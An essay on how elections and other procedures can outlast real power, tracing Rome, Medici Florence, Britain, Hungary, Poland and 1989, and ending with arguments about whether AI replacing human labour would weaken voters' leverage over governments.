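The emperor Caligula returned the elections to the people in AD 38 but took them away again within about two years. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 59.20* that the change failed because the voters had become careless after a long time without acting as free people. Usually only as many candidates came forward as there were posts to fill, and when there were more, they arranged the result among themselves. Dio concludes that democracy survived only in appearance.

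Other events in the same chapter suggest a simpler explanation. Caligula had just dismissed both consuls, partly because they had failed to proclaim a thanksgiving on his birthday. He broke their rods of office, and one of them killed himself. The people then elected Domitius as a replacement, but Caligula had already chosen him. Few candidates would spend a fortune courting voters for an office the emperor could take away on a whim, and voters gained little by choosing carefully among men who would have to obey him.

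Lost habits may have mattered too, but only 24 years had passed since Tiberius's accession. Most voters over fifty must have remembered the old elections, including whatever real contests there had been. Caligula had restored the right to elect officials but had not restored any power to those officials, so his experiment is a poor test of whether Romans could have governed themselves again.

After Caligula, elections went on much as they had under Tiberius. Romans continued to hold the consulship for another five centuries, and the last private citizen to hold it took office in 541.

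### Florence under the Medici

Florence used both voting and lottery to fill its highest offices, so that no family could dominate the city for long. About every five years, a commission voted on which guild members were fit to serve. Officials put the names of those who passed into bags and, according to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, kept the bags locked in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. At each election, a notary drew names until he found men who were alive, were old enough, had paid their taxes and had not held office too recently. The nine members of the Signoria, the chief executive body, served only two months, and members of two advisory councils served three and four months.

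Whoever filled the bags could influence the draw, and leading Florentines exploited this before the Medici came to power. From about 1387 they drew some members of the Signoria from a special small bag of men they considered loyal. Witt (1976), in *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, quotes Giovanni Cavalcanti, who sat in the city's councils in the 1420s. Friends told Cavalcanti that the real business of government was done at dinners and in studies, and that "many were elected to office but few to the government". Witt adds that most modern historians accept this as a fair description of the period from 1382 to 1434.

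In the 1420s, expensive wars forced Florence to borrow from its richest citizens, and Cosimo de' Medici became its largest lender. His rivals banished him in 1433. A year later, the draw for the Signoria, the city's governing council, selected members who favoured him, and they called him back and exiled his main opponents. Cosimo's allies then controlled later draws through officials called *accoppiatori*, who put only a few names of their own choosing in the bags. Florentines called this election "by hand". The notary still drew the winners, and the Medici seldom held office.

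The historian Nicolai Rubinstein reconstructed this system in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966) and found that the family had to keep defending it. The city's councils restored genuine draws in 1455 and 1465. Each time, Medici supporters regained control within three years by calling the citizens to an assembly in a square full of armed men. The citizens approved the leaders' proposals, so even these coups followed an accepted procedure.

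*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) measured the change using records of 34,546 draws and 10,375 terms of office between 1393 and 1479. Counting officeholders alone would not have revealed it, because terms stayed short, office did not become much more concentrated, and more than a hundred families entered government for the first time. But a man's surname and party became much better predictors of whether he would get a post. Families close to the Medici gained a great many offices, while their opponents lost theirs or got fewer.

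Holding office also became more profitable. Before the Medici, each extra term was associated with a rise of about one percentile in a man's rank in the city's wealth distribution. Because the draws for office were close to random, Belloc and colleagues could separate the effect of holding office from the advantages of the men who held it. When they did, the rise disappeared. Under the Medici, each extra term was associated with a rise of 2.85 percentiles by 1457 and 4.54 by 1480. These later draws were not random, so the same check is not possible, and some of these men may have grown rich for other reasons. However, the city also began paying members of the Medici faction higher interest on their loans to it, which is harder to explain without favoritism.

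Historians still argue about whether the Medici were rulers or only very influential citizens. *The Medici*, Baker's 2016 review of a collection of essays, traces the argument to Rubinstein and Philip Jones. Rubinstein emphasised that the old institutions continued and that the Medici relied on legal methods, unlike the lords of Milan. Jones thought the difference hardly mattered in practice, because a small group of rich families ran every Italian city and republican institutions often survived only in form. Of the collection's 22 contributors, eight place the Medici in neither category. One of the others, Jane Black, argues that the Medici had more freedom to act than the dukes of Milan.

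The two sides disagree partly about which question matters. Rubinstein's evidence shows that the Medici could not simply give orders and that opponents could use the councils against them. Belloc and colleagues' figures show that someone outside the Medici network had a much lower chance of office than the rules suggested. Both can be true, since the law could still restrain the leading family even if an ordinary guild member could no longer rely on the draw for a fair chance of office.

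This arrangement lasted sixty years, until a French invasion in 1494 led the Florentines to expel the Medici. The new republic stopped the lottery and let a council of more than 3,000 citizens choose officials. The Medici returned in 1512, with a Spanish army camped nearby, and brought the lottery back under their control. They lost the city again in 1527 and regained it in 1530, after Emperor Charles V's troops besieged it. Two years later their supporters abolished the Signoria and recognised Alessandro de' Medici as duke. By then the family owed its position to the emperor, so it had less reason to keep up republican appearances.

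### Britain and its monarchy

The British monarchy lost power but kept its ceremonies. The journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic description in *The English Constitution* (1867), where he called the country a "disguised republic". He distinguished the "dignified" parts of the constitution, which win people's reverence, from the "efficient" parts, which govern. Queen Victoria was the chief dignified part, and the main efficient part was the cabinet, a committee of ministers that the House of Commons in effect chose and could remove.

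The British monarchy lost its power gradually and mostly without changes to its legal rights. After 1689, no monarch could raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without parliament's consent, so ministers needed the support of the Commons. But kings could still use money, honours and government jobs to influence who sat there. In 1783 George III dismissed a government that had a majority in the Commons and appointed William Pitt, who won the election that followed. William IV tried much the same thing in 1834, when he replaced Lord Melbourne with Robert Peel. By then reforms had reduced the number of jobs the Crown could hand out and abolished many of the smallest constituencies. Peel failed to win a majority, the king had to take Melbourne back within months, and no monarch has dismissed a government since.

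Queen Victoria still had enormous legal powers. In his introduction to the second edition of *The English Constitution*, Bagehot noted that she could disband the army, sell off the navy and give up Cornwall to make peace, without asking parliament. He thought that in practice she had only the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He may have understated her influence, since her letters, published after her death, show that she pressed ministers hard over appointments and foreign policy.

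Bagehot thought it was useful that the monarchy disguised who held power. He believed that most people obeyed the government because they revered the queen, and that they hardly understood what a cabinet was. In his view, they could accept a large change in who governed them because nothing they cared about seemed to have changed. He was no champion of popular rule, and the Commons he described was not very democratic, since only about one man in five in England and Wales, and no women, could vote when he began writing. The monarchy's power passed first to a house that a minority elected, and ordinary people gained control of it only as parliament widened the vote between 1867 and 1928.

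Some of the monarchy's old powers then helped elected governments. The king could create as many members of the House of Lords as he liked, and in November 1910 ministers got George V to promise secretly that he would create hundreds if the Lords refused to give up their veto over legislation. The promise became public in 1911, and the Lords gave way. But prime ministers have also used the Crown's remaining powers to avoid parliament. In 2019 Elizabeth II suspended it for five weeks on Boris Johnson's advice, and the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful. The monarch still appoints every prime minister and signs every act, more than 180 years after William IV found that he could not choose his own government.

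### What the cases have in common

In all three states, power moved to a step before the official decision. Roman voters approved men whom the emperor and Senate had selected, and the Florentine notary drew names from bags that the Medici's allies had filled. A British monarch appoints as prime minister whoever can already command a majority in the Commons. The final step could stay the same because the earlier one had settled its result. Those who controlled the earlier step also had something that others badly needed, whether an army, credit or the power to grant taxes.

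None of these changes was well hidden. Gallus, Cavalcanti's friends and Bagehot all described what had happened, and the Florentine councils twice acted against it. Rome's elections show that a procedure can continue for centuries after it has stopped deciding anything, even when people know that it is empty.

The cases of Rome, Florence and Britain cannot show how often states keep their procedures after power has moved, since they were chosen for having done so. To estimate a rate, a historian would have to list every state whose procedures worked at some date and follow all of them forward. That would include states where voters kept control, states where rulers openly abolished elections, and states where attempts to take power failed. Walter of Brienne, for instance, tried to make himself lord of Florence in 1342, and the Florentines drove him out within a year.

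Such a list would also miss some cases, since a small city whose elections quietly lost their force may have had no historian to record it. It is also unclear how to count the cases historians do know. Florence could count as one loss of control or as several, separated by partial recoveries in 1455, 1465, 1494 and 1527. Neither Rome nor Florence had mass parties or votes for all adults, so even a reliable rate of such losses among states like them might not apply to a modern democracy.

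## Can voters win back control through weakened elections?

Roman voters never regained the power to choose their magistrates. Caligula briefly restored the vote, but this failed because he could still overrule the result. Hungarians, by contrast, voted out Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in April 2026, after he had spent sixteen years rewriting the constitution, the electoral law and the rules for broadcasters to suit his party. Poles had removed a similar government in 2023, but its successor has struggled to undo that government's changes.

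### Weakening checks by lawful steps

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defines backsliding as any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy. She found that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one at a time, usually through laws that parliament passes or courts uphold. He can cite his election victory as a mandate for each step.

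Kim Lane Scheppele, an American legal scholar who has studied Hungary for decades, calls the method *Autocratic Legalism* in a 2018 essay of that name. She advises people to be suspicious when an elected leader keeps attacking the institutions meant to check him, even if he does so lawfully. Each law may look ordinary on its own. In 2011, Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which is not an unusual age to retire, but the change forced out about a tenth of the country's judges, including many in senior posts. The European Union's highest court ruled against it the following year, but by then other people held many of those posts.

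Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, uses evidence from sixteen countries to explain why opponents often fail to stop backsliding. The leader usually controls the legislature, polarisation keeps his supporters loyal, and his small steps against democracy divide and disorient the opposition. The last point fits Fearon's argument that citizens struggle to unite against violations too minor to set off a revolt.

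In 2002, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named the resulting kind of government "competitive authoritarianism". Opposition parties can campaign, win seats and occasionally take power, but the incumbents abuse public money, the courts and the media so heavily that the contest is unfair. The incumbents go to so much trouble to win because the winner really governs, unlike in the invented republic, where elections are fair but decide nothing.

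### How large is the decline?

The best-known measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that relies on the judgements of thousands of scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries lie close to the line. It finds 18 countries becoming more democratic and 44 becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005.

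The size of the decline depends heavily on how countries are averaged. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the average country's score has fallen by a tenth since its peak of 0.41 in 2012 and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average has fallen by 30 per cent since 2003 and is back at its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted figure because democracy is about people. It does show the change for the average person, but a few large countries, above all India and the United States, account for much of the drop. The unweighted average is a better guide to how often democracies decay.

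Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that even the smaller decline might not be real. They used indicators that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier as the press wrote more about backsliding. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss the subtler methods of modern incumbents, and that their own checks found little evidence that the experts had grown more pessimistic.

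Hungary shows what each method can miss. Until 2026, a count of election defeats would have shown only that Orbán's party, Fidesz, kept winning, as a popular party might in a fair contest. V-Dem's experts recognised the unfairness and classed Hungary as an "electoral autocracy" at the end of 2025. Less than four months later, Fidesz lost an election and left office. The label reasonably described how fair Hungarian elections were, but it was a poor guide to whether the government could lose one.

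V-Dem's definition of democracy also requires elected officials to hold power in practice, so the invented republic should not qualify. But an expert would first have to notice that the ministry, the lenders and the generals were overruling the government, and indicators of electoral fairness would not help the expert notice this.

### Empty procedures regain force in 1989

For decades, Soviet voters had received ballot papers with a single name on them. They had the right to cross it out, and a candidate needed more than half the votes to win. But a voter who approved could drop the paper straight into the box, so anyone who stopped at a booth with a pencil drew attention. Official results routinely gave the candidates over 99 per cent.

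In March 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev held elections to a new Congress of People's Deputies. He allowed more than one candidate for each seat, but hundreds of districts still had only one, and public organisations such as the Communist Party filled a third of the 2,250 seats themselves. This time many voters crossed out the names of candidates they opposed, and the party chief of the Leningrad region lost even though he stood unopposed. Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had removed as head of the party in Moscow, won about 89 per cent of the vote there. Party members still took nearly nine-tenths of the seats, a larger share than in the previous parliament, so counting seats by party alone would have suggested that the Communists had grown stronger.

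Poland's communist government had made a more cautious bargain with Solidarity, a trade union it had banned after imposing martial law in 1981. The communists and their allies would keep 299 of the 460 seats in the lower house however people voted. The other 161 seats, and all 100 in a new senate, would be open to competition. In June 1989 Solidarity won all 161 seats and 99 of the 100 in the senate. Voters also rejected all but two of the 35 senior figures who stood unopposed on a national list, by crossing out their names.

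The government still had a comfortable majority in the lower house on paper, but the communists had held only 173 seats since June. The other 103 belonged to two small parties that had voted with them for forty years. In August those parties changed sides, which gave Solidarity the support of 264 deputies, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist, became prime minister. The two parties could have brought down earlier governments if the communists had lacked a majority then too, but they would also have needed a reason to think they could survive doing it.

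Events outside the election gave them that reason. Strikes in 1988 had convinced many Polish leaders that they could not reform a failing economy without Solidarity's cooperation. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system and announced cuts to Soviet forces in eastern Europe. Polish communists could no longer assume that Soviet troops would rescue them. Force remained possible where rulers had soldiers willing to use it, as in Beijing, where Chinese troops were killing protesters on the day of the first round of Poland's election.

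The elections still mattered because they revealed how little support the communists had, which surprised both sides, and because the existing parliament gave Poles a way to change the government without a fight. But Poland's rulers would probably never have allowed the contest without the strikes and Gorbachev's new policy. The old Polish and Soviet procedures could regain their force because the offices they filled had real legal powers and the party that had controlled those offices was losing control. Caligula, by contrast, had lost none of his power when he gave Romans back the vote.

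### How often do incumbents lose?

Marc Howard and Philip Roessler (2006) examined 50 elections in competitive authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2002. Fifteen led to a freer political system. Such an outcome was much more likely when opposition parties had formed a coalition. But parties may find it easier to unite when the government already looks weak.

Removing an incumbent doesn't always bring democracy. Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from the early 1990s to 2008. Fewer than half became democracies, and in roughly ten others the incumbents fell but their successors ruled in much the same way. A new president inherits compliant courts and state television, and may choose to keep using them.

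More recent research gives a higher rate of recovery. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and four co-authors, identifies 102 "U-turns" since 1900, in which a country became less democratic and soon afterwards more democratic again. About half of all periods of decline ended this way, as did 73 per cent of those in the last thirty years. Nine in ten U-turns restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. These figures include recoveries that began with mass protest or foreign intervention, so they don't measure how well elections work on their own.

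Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr replied in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most of the recent recoveries did not last, and that decline usually resumed within a few years. Both findings can be true, because a country may recover its old score and lose it again at the next change of government. The success rate then depends on how long researchers track each country. Nord and colleagues themselves cite Zambia as an example of how fragile a U-turn can be.

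Even so, current backsliding seems easier to reverse than past coups, as Bermeo concluded in 2016. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, likewise thinks the present wave is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually leaves regimes that are less consolidated and less violent.

Recovery may depend on luck. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where democracy survived an elected leader's attack with similar countries where it did not. The leaders in both groups used much the same tactics against judges, journalists and civil society. Where democracy survived, the leaders had also made serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders, that cost them office. The political scientist Javier Corrales is more hopeful about what opponents can do. In the ECPS interview *Even Rigged Elections Can Still Produce Competitive Outcomes*, he argues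 that party coordination, mobilisation and surviving institutional constraints still offer ways to remove such leaders. Both views may be right, since an opposition must already be organised to benefit from a leader's mistake.

### Poland after 2023

The Loop's *Autocratic legalism* notes that V-Dem's 2021 report ranked Poland first in the world for its move towards autocracy and Hungary second. The Law and Justice party had governed Poland since 2015. It filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own choices, let parliament select most members of the council that nominates judges, and turned public television into a party broadcaster. It never had the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution.

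In Poland's October 2023 election, with turnout at 74 per cent, Law and Justice came first but won only 194 of 460 seats. Three opposition alliances won 248 between them and made Donald Tusk prime minister that December. Their coalition could pass laws but lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, which is 276 votes if every deputy is present. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed some bills and sent others to the Constitutional Tribunal, so the coalition's plans for the courts stalled.

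The government sometimes went around these obstacles. Within days of taking office, its culture minister used company law to dismiss the heads of the public broadcasters, bypassing a media council that Law and Justice had created. The government also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal. Its supporters argued that no one had to obey bodies formed in breach of the constitution. Critics, including some who had opposed Law and Justice, worried that each new government would decide for itself which courts to obey.

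Voters kept one of the obstacles in place. In June 2025, with Duda's final term ending, they elected Karol Nawrocki president with just under 51 per cent of the vote. Law and Justice had supported him, and he soon began vetoing bills too. Tusk's difficulties therefore come partly from a divided electorate that gave parliament to one side and the presidency to the other. The Tribunal is a better example of lost control, since its judges serve for nine years and can outlast the majority that chose them.

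Judges nominated by the disputed council are harder to deal with than a few political appointees, who are fairly simple to remove. There are well over 2,000 of these judges, and they have ruled on divorces, debts and prison sentences. If their appointments were void, many of those rulings might be too, and people have since remarried, bought houses and gone to prison on the basis of them.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

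In 2010 Fidesz won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. It adopted a new one the following year without opposition votes. It also placed many rules, including those on courts and elections, in laws that only a two-thirds majority could amend, so a later government with an ordinary majority would have been unable to change Orbán's choices on these subjects.

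Hungary's new electoral law gave the largest party a generous bonus. Voters choose 106 members in local districts and 93 from national party lists. If a candidate wins a district by 30,000 votes to 20,000, the loser's 20,000 votes go to his party's list as compensation. But the winner's party also adds nearly all of her 10,000-vote lead to its list. In 2014 this system helped Fidesz win two-thirds of the seats with 45 per cent of the vote.

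The same rules helped the opposition in 2026. Most of it united behind Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Orbán's circle until 2024. Gizińska (2026), in *Elections in Hungary*, reported that Tisza had 138 of the 199 seats with 98.9 per cent of the votes counted. According to Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Tisza won 54 per cent of the vote and about 70 per cent of the seats, while Fidesz won 38 per cent of the vote and 26 per cent of the seats. In 2022 Fidesz had also won 54 per cent of the vote, and received 68 per cent of the seats. Turnout rose from about 70 to 79 per cent between the two elections.

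Orbán conceded that night, calling the result "painful for us, but clear" (RFE/RL, *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*). Magyar's government took office in May. It soon suspended the news service of public radio and television, which it accused of broadcasting Fidesz propaganda, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics said Orbán had used to intimidate them (AP, *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*, 2026).

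Unlike Tusk, Magyar could amend the constitution to remove a hostile president. The president, Tamás Sulyok, owed his post to the old Fidesz majority and refused to resign. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to six, with Fidesz staying away, for a constitutional amendment that ended his term. Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that the amendment also limited members of parliament to 12 years in total and made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, which would remove the court's head, an Orbán ally. Sulyok signed it five days later. He objected that it violated constitutional principles, but Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "no constitutional means of acting against" it.

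Some groups that welcomed the end of Orbán's rule disliked Magyar's methods. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned before the vote that the rushed plan to remove the president and the head of the court lacked due-process safeguards. Fidesz complained to the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, that the amendment had also ended five constitutional judges' terms early. The party argued that barring long-serving members of parliament restricts voters' freedom to choose, according to Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026). Fidesz has an obvious interest in saying so, but the limit does keep several of its leading politicians off the next ballot. So does a separate eight-year limit for prime ministers, which counts Orbán's past terms, according to Bayer's *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*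 (2026).

The Venice Commission visited Budapest in late October, but its recommendations are not legally binding (Infostart, *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság*, 2026). Sadurski describes Magyar as turning Fidesz's own weapons against it, and leaves open whether that will be good for Hungarian democracy.

Sulyok's successor, András Baka, once lost a post in the same way. Parliament elected him president on 11 August. Fidesz had removed him as head of Hungary's supreme court in 2011, before his term was over, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled the removal unlawful, according to Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026). In both cases, a party with two-thirds of the seats used a constitutional change to remove an official it could not otherwise dismiss, although an independent judge has a stronger claim to security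 in office than a president who is supposed to represent the nation.

### When a loss can be reversed

Hungary's new government has more power than Poland's largely because it won more seats. A constitutional majority requires 133 of the 199 seats. On the preliminary count, Tisza would have fallen short with six fewer seats, and Magyar would then have faced a hostile president and laws he could not amend. Orbán had protected his system by requiring two-thirds majorities to change it, but he kept an electoral law that could give a single party two-thirds of the seats with little more than half the vote.

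Votes could undo so much in Hungary because the incumbents still depended on a count they did not fully control, and accepted it when they lost. In Venezuela, voting did not remove the incumbent. After the presidential election of July 2024, opposition volunteers collected printed tallies from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, which showed their candidate, Edmundo González, with about two-thirds of the vote. The electoral authority declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The army stood by Maduro, and he began a new term in January 2025, even though Venezuelans had done their part as voters as fully as the Hungarians had.

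Even after a real change of government, some losses are easier to reverse than others. A hostile president's term runs out, and a large enough majority can repeal a law. Public money that has gone to a ruling party's friends is harder to recover, since investigators have to trace it and courts have to hear each case. Hungary's July amendment set up an office to recover such money. According to Qazinform's *Hungarian parliament votes to remove president as sweeping constitutional reform begins*, its heads will need a two-thirds vote in parliament and will serve six years, so they too may outlast the government that chose them.

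Magyar wants a new constitution that future two-thirds majorities cannot easily rewrite. Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* reports that the government will draft it with advice from a 40-member council, to which the governing party names ten members. The government says it intends to hold a referendum but has not scheduled one. Such a constitution would make it harder for a future government to do what Orbán did in 2011, but also harder for voters to change whatever Tisza writes into it. Tisza won its two-thirds majority under an electoral law that Orbán designed, which Magyar has promised to replace before the next election.

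## If a government no longer needs its citizens' work, do votes lose their force?

Poland's communists agreed to the elections of 1989 partly because strikes had shown that the economy could not recover without the strikers. The state needed the work of the same people who then voted against the communists. Several writers on AI think most people could one day still have a vote but no work that anyone needs, and that their votes would then count for much less.

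### The dependence argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Governments answer to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight, staff the state and obey without constant force.
2. AI could supply much of what governments now get from citizens.
3. The less a government needs its citizens, the less it loses by ignoring them.
4. A government can ignore voters without cancelling elections, so elections could continue while their results matter less and less.

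Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a state's dependence on its citizens' work may do more than voting to keep it responsive, and that people overlook this because no one has seen a state without that dependence. A government that relies on taxes from skilled work has a reason to run good schools. It also has to avoid angering the families of its soldiers and police, as well as the soldiers and police themselves, who could overthrow it or let others do so.

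Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that labour is a form of wealth nobody can seize. A government can lock workers up, but it can't take their ability to work and give it to someone else. Workers can also withhold their labour in a general strike, which people who live on state benefits can't do. She expects governments to share out some of the wealth from AI, but thinks this would leave people depending on the state's good intentions. Kulveit and colleagues add that such payments would give the state economic leverage over its citizens, reversing the present relationship.

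*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." Drago and Laine argue that states and companies have two reasons to care about ordinary people: people bring in money, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. AI that replaced workers would remove the financial reason. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, the state would no longer gain anything by paying for schools.

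The schools example assumes part of what the argument has to prove, namely that votes have little force when the government has no financial reason to do what voters want. Parents can vote for a party that promises to fund schools, which gives a government that wants to stay in office a reason to fund them, whether or not educated people bring in revenue.

### What rulers gave for taxes and soldiers

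Two classic books support the claim that rulers give people rights because they depend on those people. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars. To get money, men and supplies, they had to bargain with the people who had them, and parliaments and legal rights came partly from this bargaining. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that rulers raise as much revenue as they can, but that collecting taxes by force is expensive. They therefore rely on what she called quasi-voluntary compliance. Most people pay without being individually forced to, as long as they think that the government keeps its promises and that other people are paying too, although they also know that the law punishes evaders.

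Both books explain why a ruler would offer something in return for taxes, but not why he would offer everyone a vote. Eighteenth-century Britain collected heavy taxes with the consent of a parliament that only a small minority of men had elected.

Mass armies gave rulers a reason to bargain with poorer men. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compiled data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to feed itself largely from the land it marched through, and a million soldiers in one place would soon have starved. Railways and the telegraph allowed states to supply and command armies of up to a tenth of their population. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first moved troops by rail on a large scale, and shrank after about 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets precisely. The researchers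 found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, although many scholars credit it with inventing the nation in arms. They are less sure of the effect of missiles than of railways, but in their account technology was the main influence on how many soldiers a great power wanted.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether men got the vote in return for fighting. Their data cover 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and governments extended it to more classes of men in 47 of them. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during wars. This fits a bargain in which a government gave the vote to men whose lives it was risking. If rulers had instead feared a revolt by armed men, they would have made most of their concessions after the war, when the soldiers came home, and would have conceded other democratic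 reforms as well. The study found no link between conscription and those reforms. Women also won the vote, though hardly any state conscripted them, so military need explains only part of how voting spread.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, adds that industrial economies needed educated workers, which gave the rich a reason to accept public schooling and wider political rights. He also points out a weakness in this explanation. Schooling takes decades to pay off and the gains spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to want it.

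Mass war may have contributed more than universal suffrage to the rise of progressive taxation. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that it did, according to the political science site Good Authority. They argue that when a state conscripts ordinary men, people demand that the rich make a sacrifice too. The reviewer in the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich* accepts that mass war and progressive taxation went together but finds little evidence for this explanation. In Stanford FSI's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says he does not expect very high top tax rates to return, because he thinks states will fight future wars with drones and professional soldiers.

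The end of mass armies partly tests the dependence argument. After the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, Americans kept the vote, but the top rate of federal income tax fell from 70 per cent to 37 per cent today. The high rate may have depended on mass service. Public spending on pensions and health care grew as a share of the economy over the same period, so losing this leverage evidently did not weaken ordinary voters on every subject, perhaps because the government still needed their work and taxes.

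### States that live on oil and diamonds

A rentier state gets most of its money from a source such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work, so it resembles the state that the dependence argument predicts. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross found some support for each of the three explanations he tested: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, it pays for strong security forces, and it makes a country richer without the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

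Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries can't show oil's effect, because many producers may have been undemocratic before they found oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect depends on the period. In the same data, oil made a transition to democracy less likely after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit.

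If Andersen and Ross are right, oil protects a government from its citizens only when the government collects the revenue. AI profits may be harder to collect. Irwin, Wu and Barez warn in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that multinational AI companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. A state whose workers lost their jobs to such a company would be short of money and more dependent on whichever companies still paid tax, rather than rich and independent of its citizens.

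Oil has also helped some democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning argues that oil can pay for public services without heavy taxes on the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. AI profits could have the same effect if they paid for benefits that the rich would otherwise fund.

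Ross (2013), a later review titled *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, judged the evidence strong that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The dependence argument makes a different prediction, which is that elections in a working democracy will lose their force. Norway, the best-known oil-rich democracy, had honest officials and decades of free elections before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

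Hadshar offers another explanation for Norway, its lower dependence on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If almost all revenue eventually came from AI, Norway's experience would offer little reassurance. But the share of revenue can't be the whole explanation either. Drago and Laine put the Democratic Republic of the Congo's share from mining at about a third, close to Norway's from oil, yet voters have far more control over the state in Norway.

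Botswana had far less time than Norway to build institutions. Prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence, and diamonds have since provided between a third and a half of government revenue in many years. The country has held regular competitive elections since independence, although the same party won all of them until 2024. That year, during a slump in diamond sales, voters left the party with four of the 61 elected seats, and the president conceded. So voters can remove a government that draws much of its income from diamonds, but these voters did it when money was running short. A government with plenty to spend might have kept their support or been less willing to leave.

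Fear of its citizens may also lead a state to serve them even when it does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over 8,000 dollars a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from how seriously each ruler took the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent heavily on public services.

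Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people in the same way once the ruler had advanced AI. Surveillance could identify rebels early, cheap autonomous drones could defeat them, and a ruler who had provided public services to keep the peace could stop providing them. If so, citizens' influence may depend more on whether police and soldiers are automated than on where tax revenue comes from.

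### Voters who do not work

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the dependence argument. Most do no paid work, and they cost the state a great deal. Yet politicians in rich democracies are often more afraid of offending them than of offending any other group. When Ronald Reagan's administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to condemn the idea.

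State benefits may even have made older people more powerful. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, made older Americans some of the country's most politically active citizens by giving them the income and free time to take part in politics and a reason to defend their payments. Her findings count against the idea that people who live on public money become passive. A population living on income from AI might likewise organise to protect it.

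When Qureshi raised the case of retired and unemployed voters in the interview, Hadshar agreed that people value political equality for its own sake, but she doubted that this value would last. She said that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and that AI might very quickly change what people believe. She may be right, but this doesn't explain why pensioners are so influential today.

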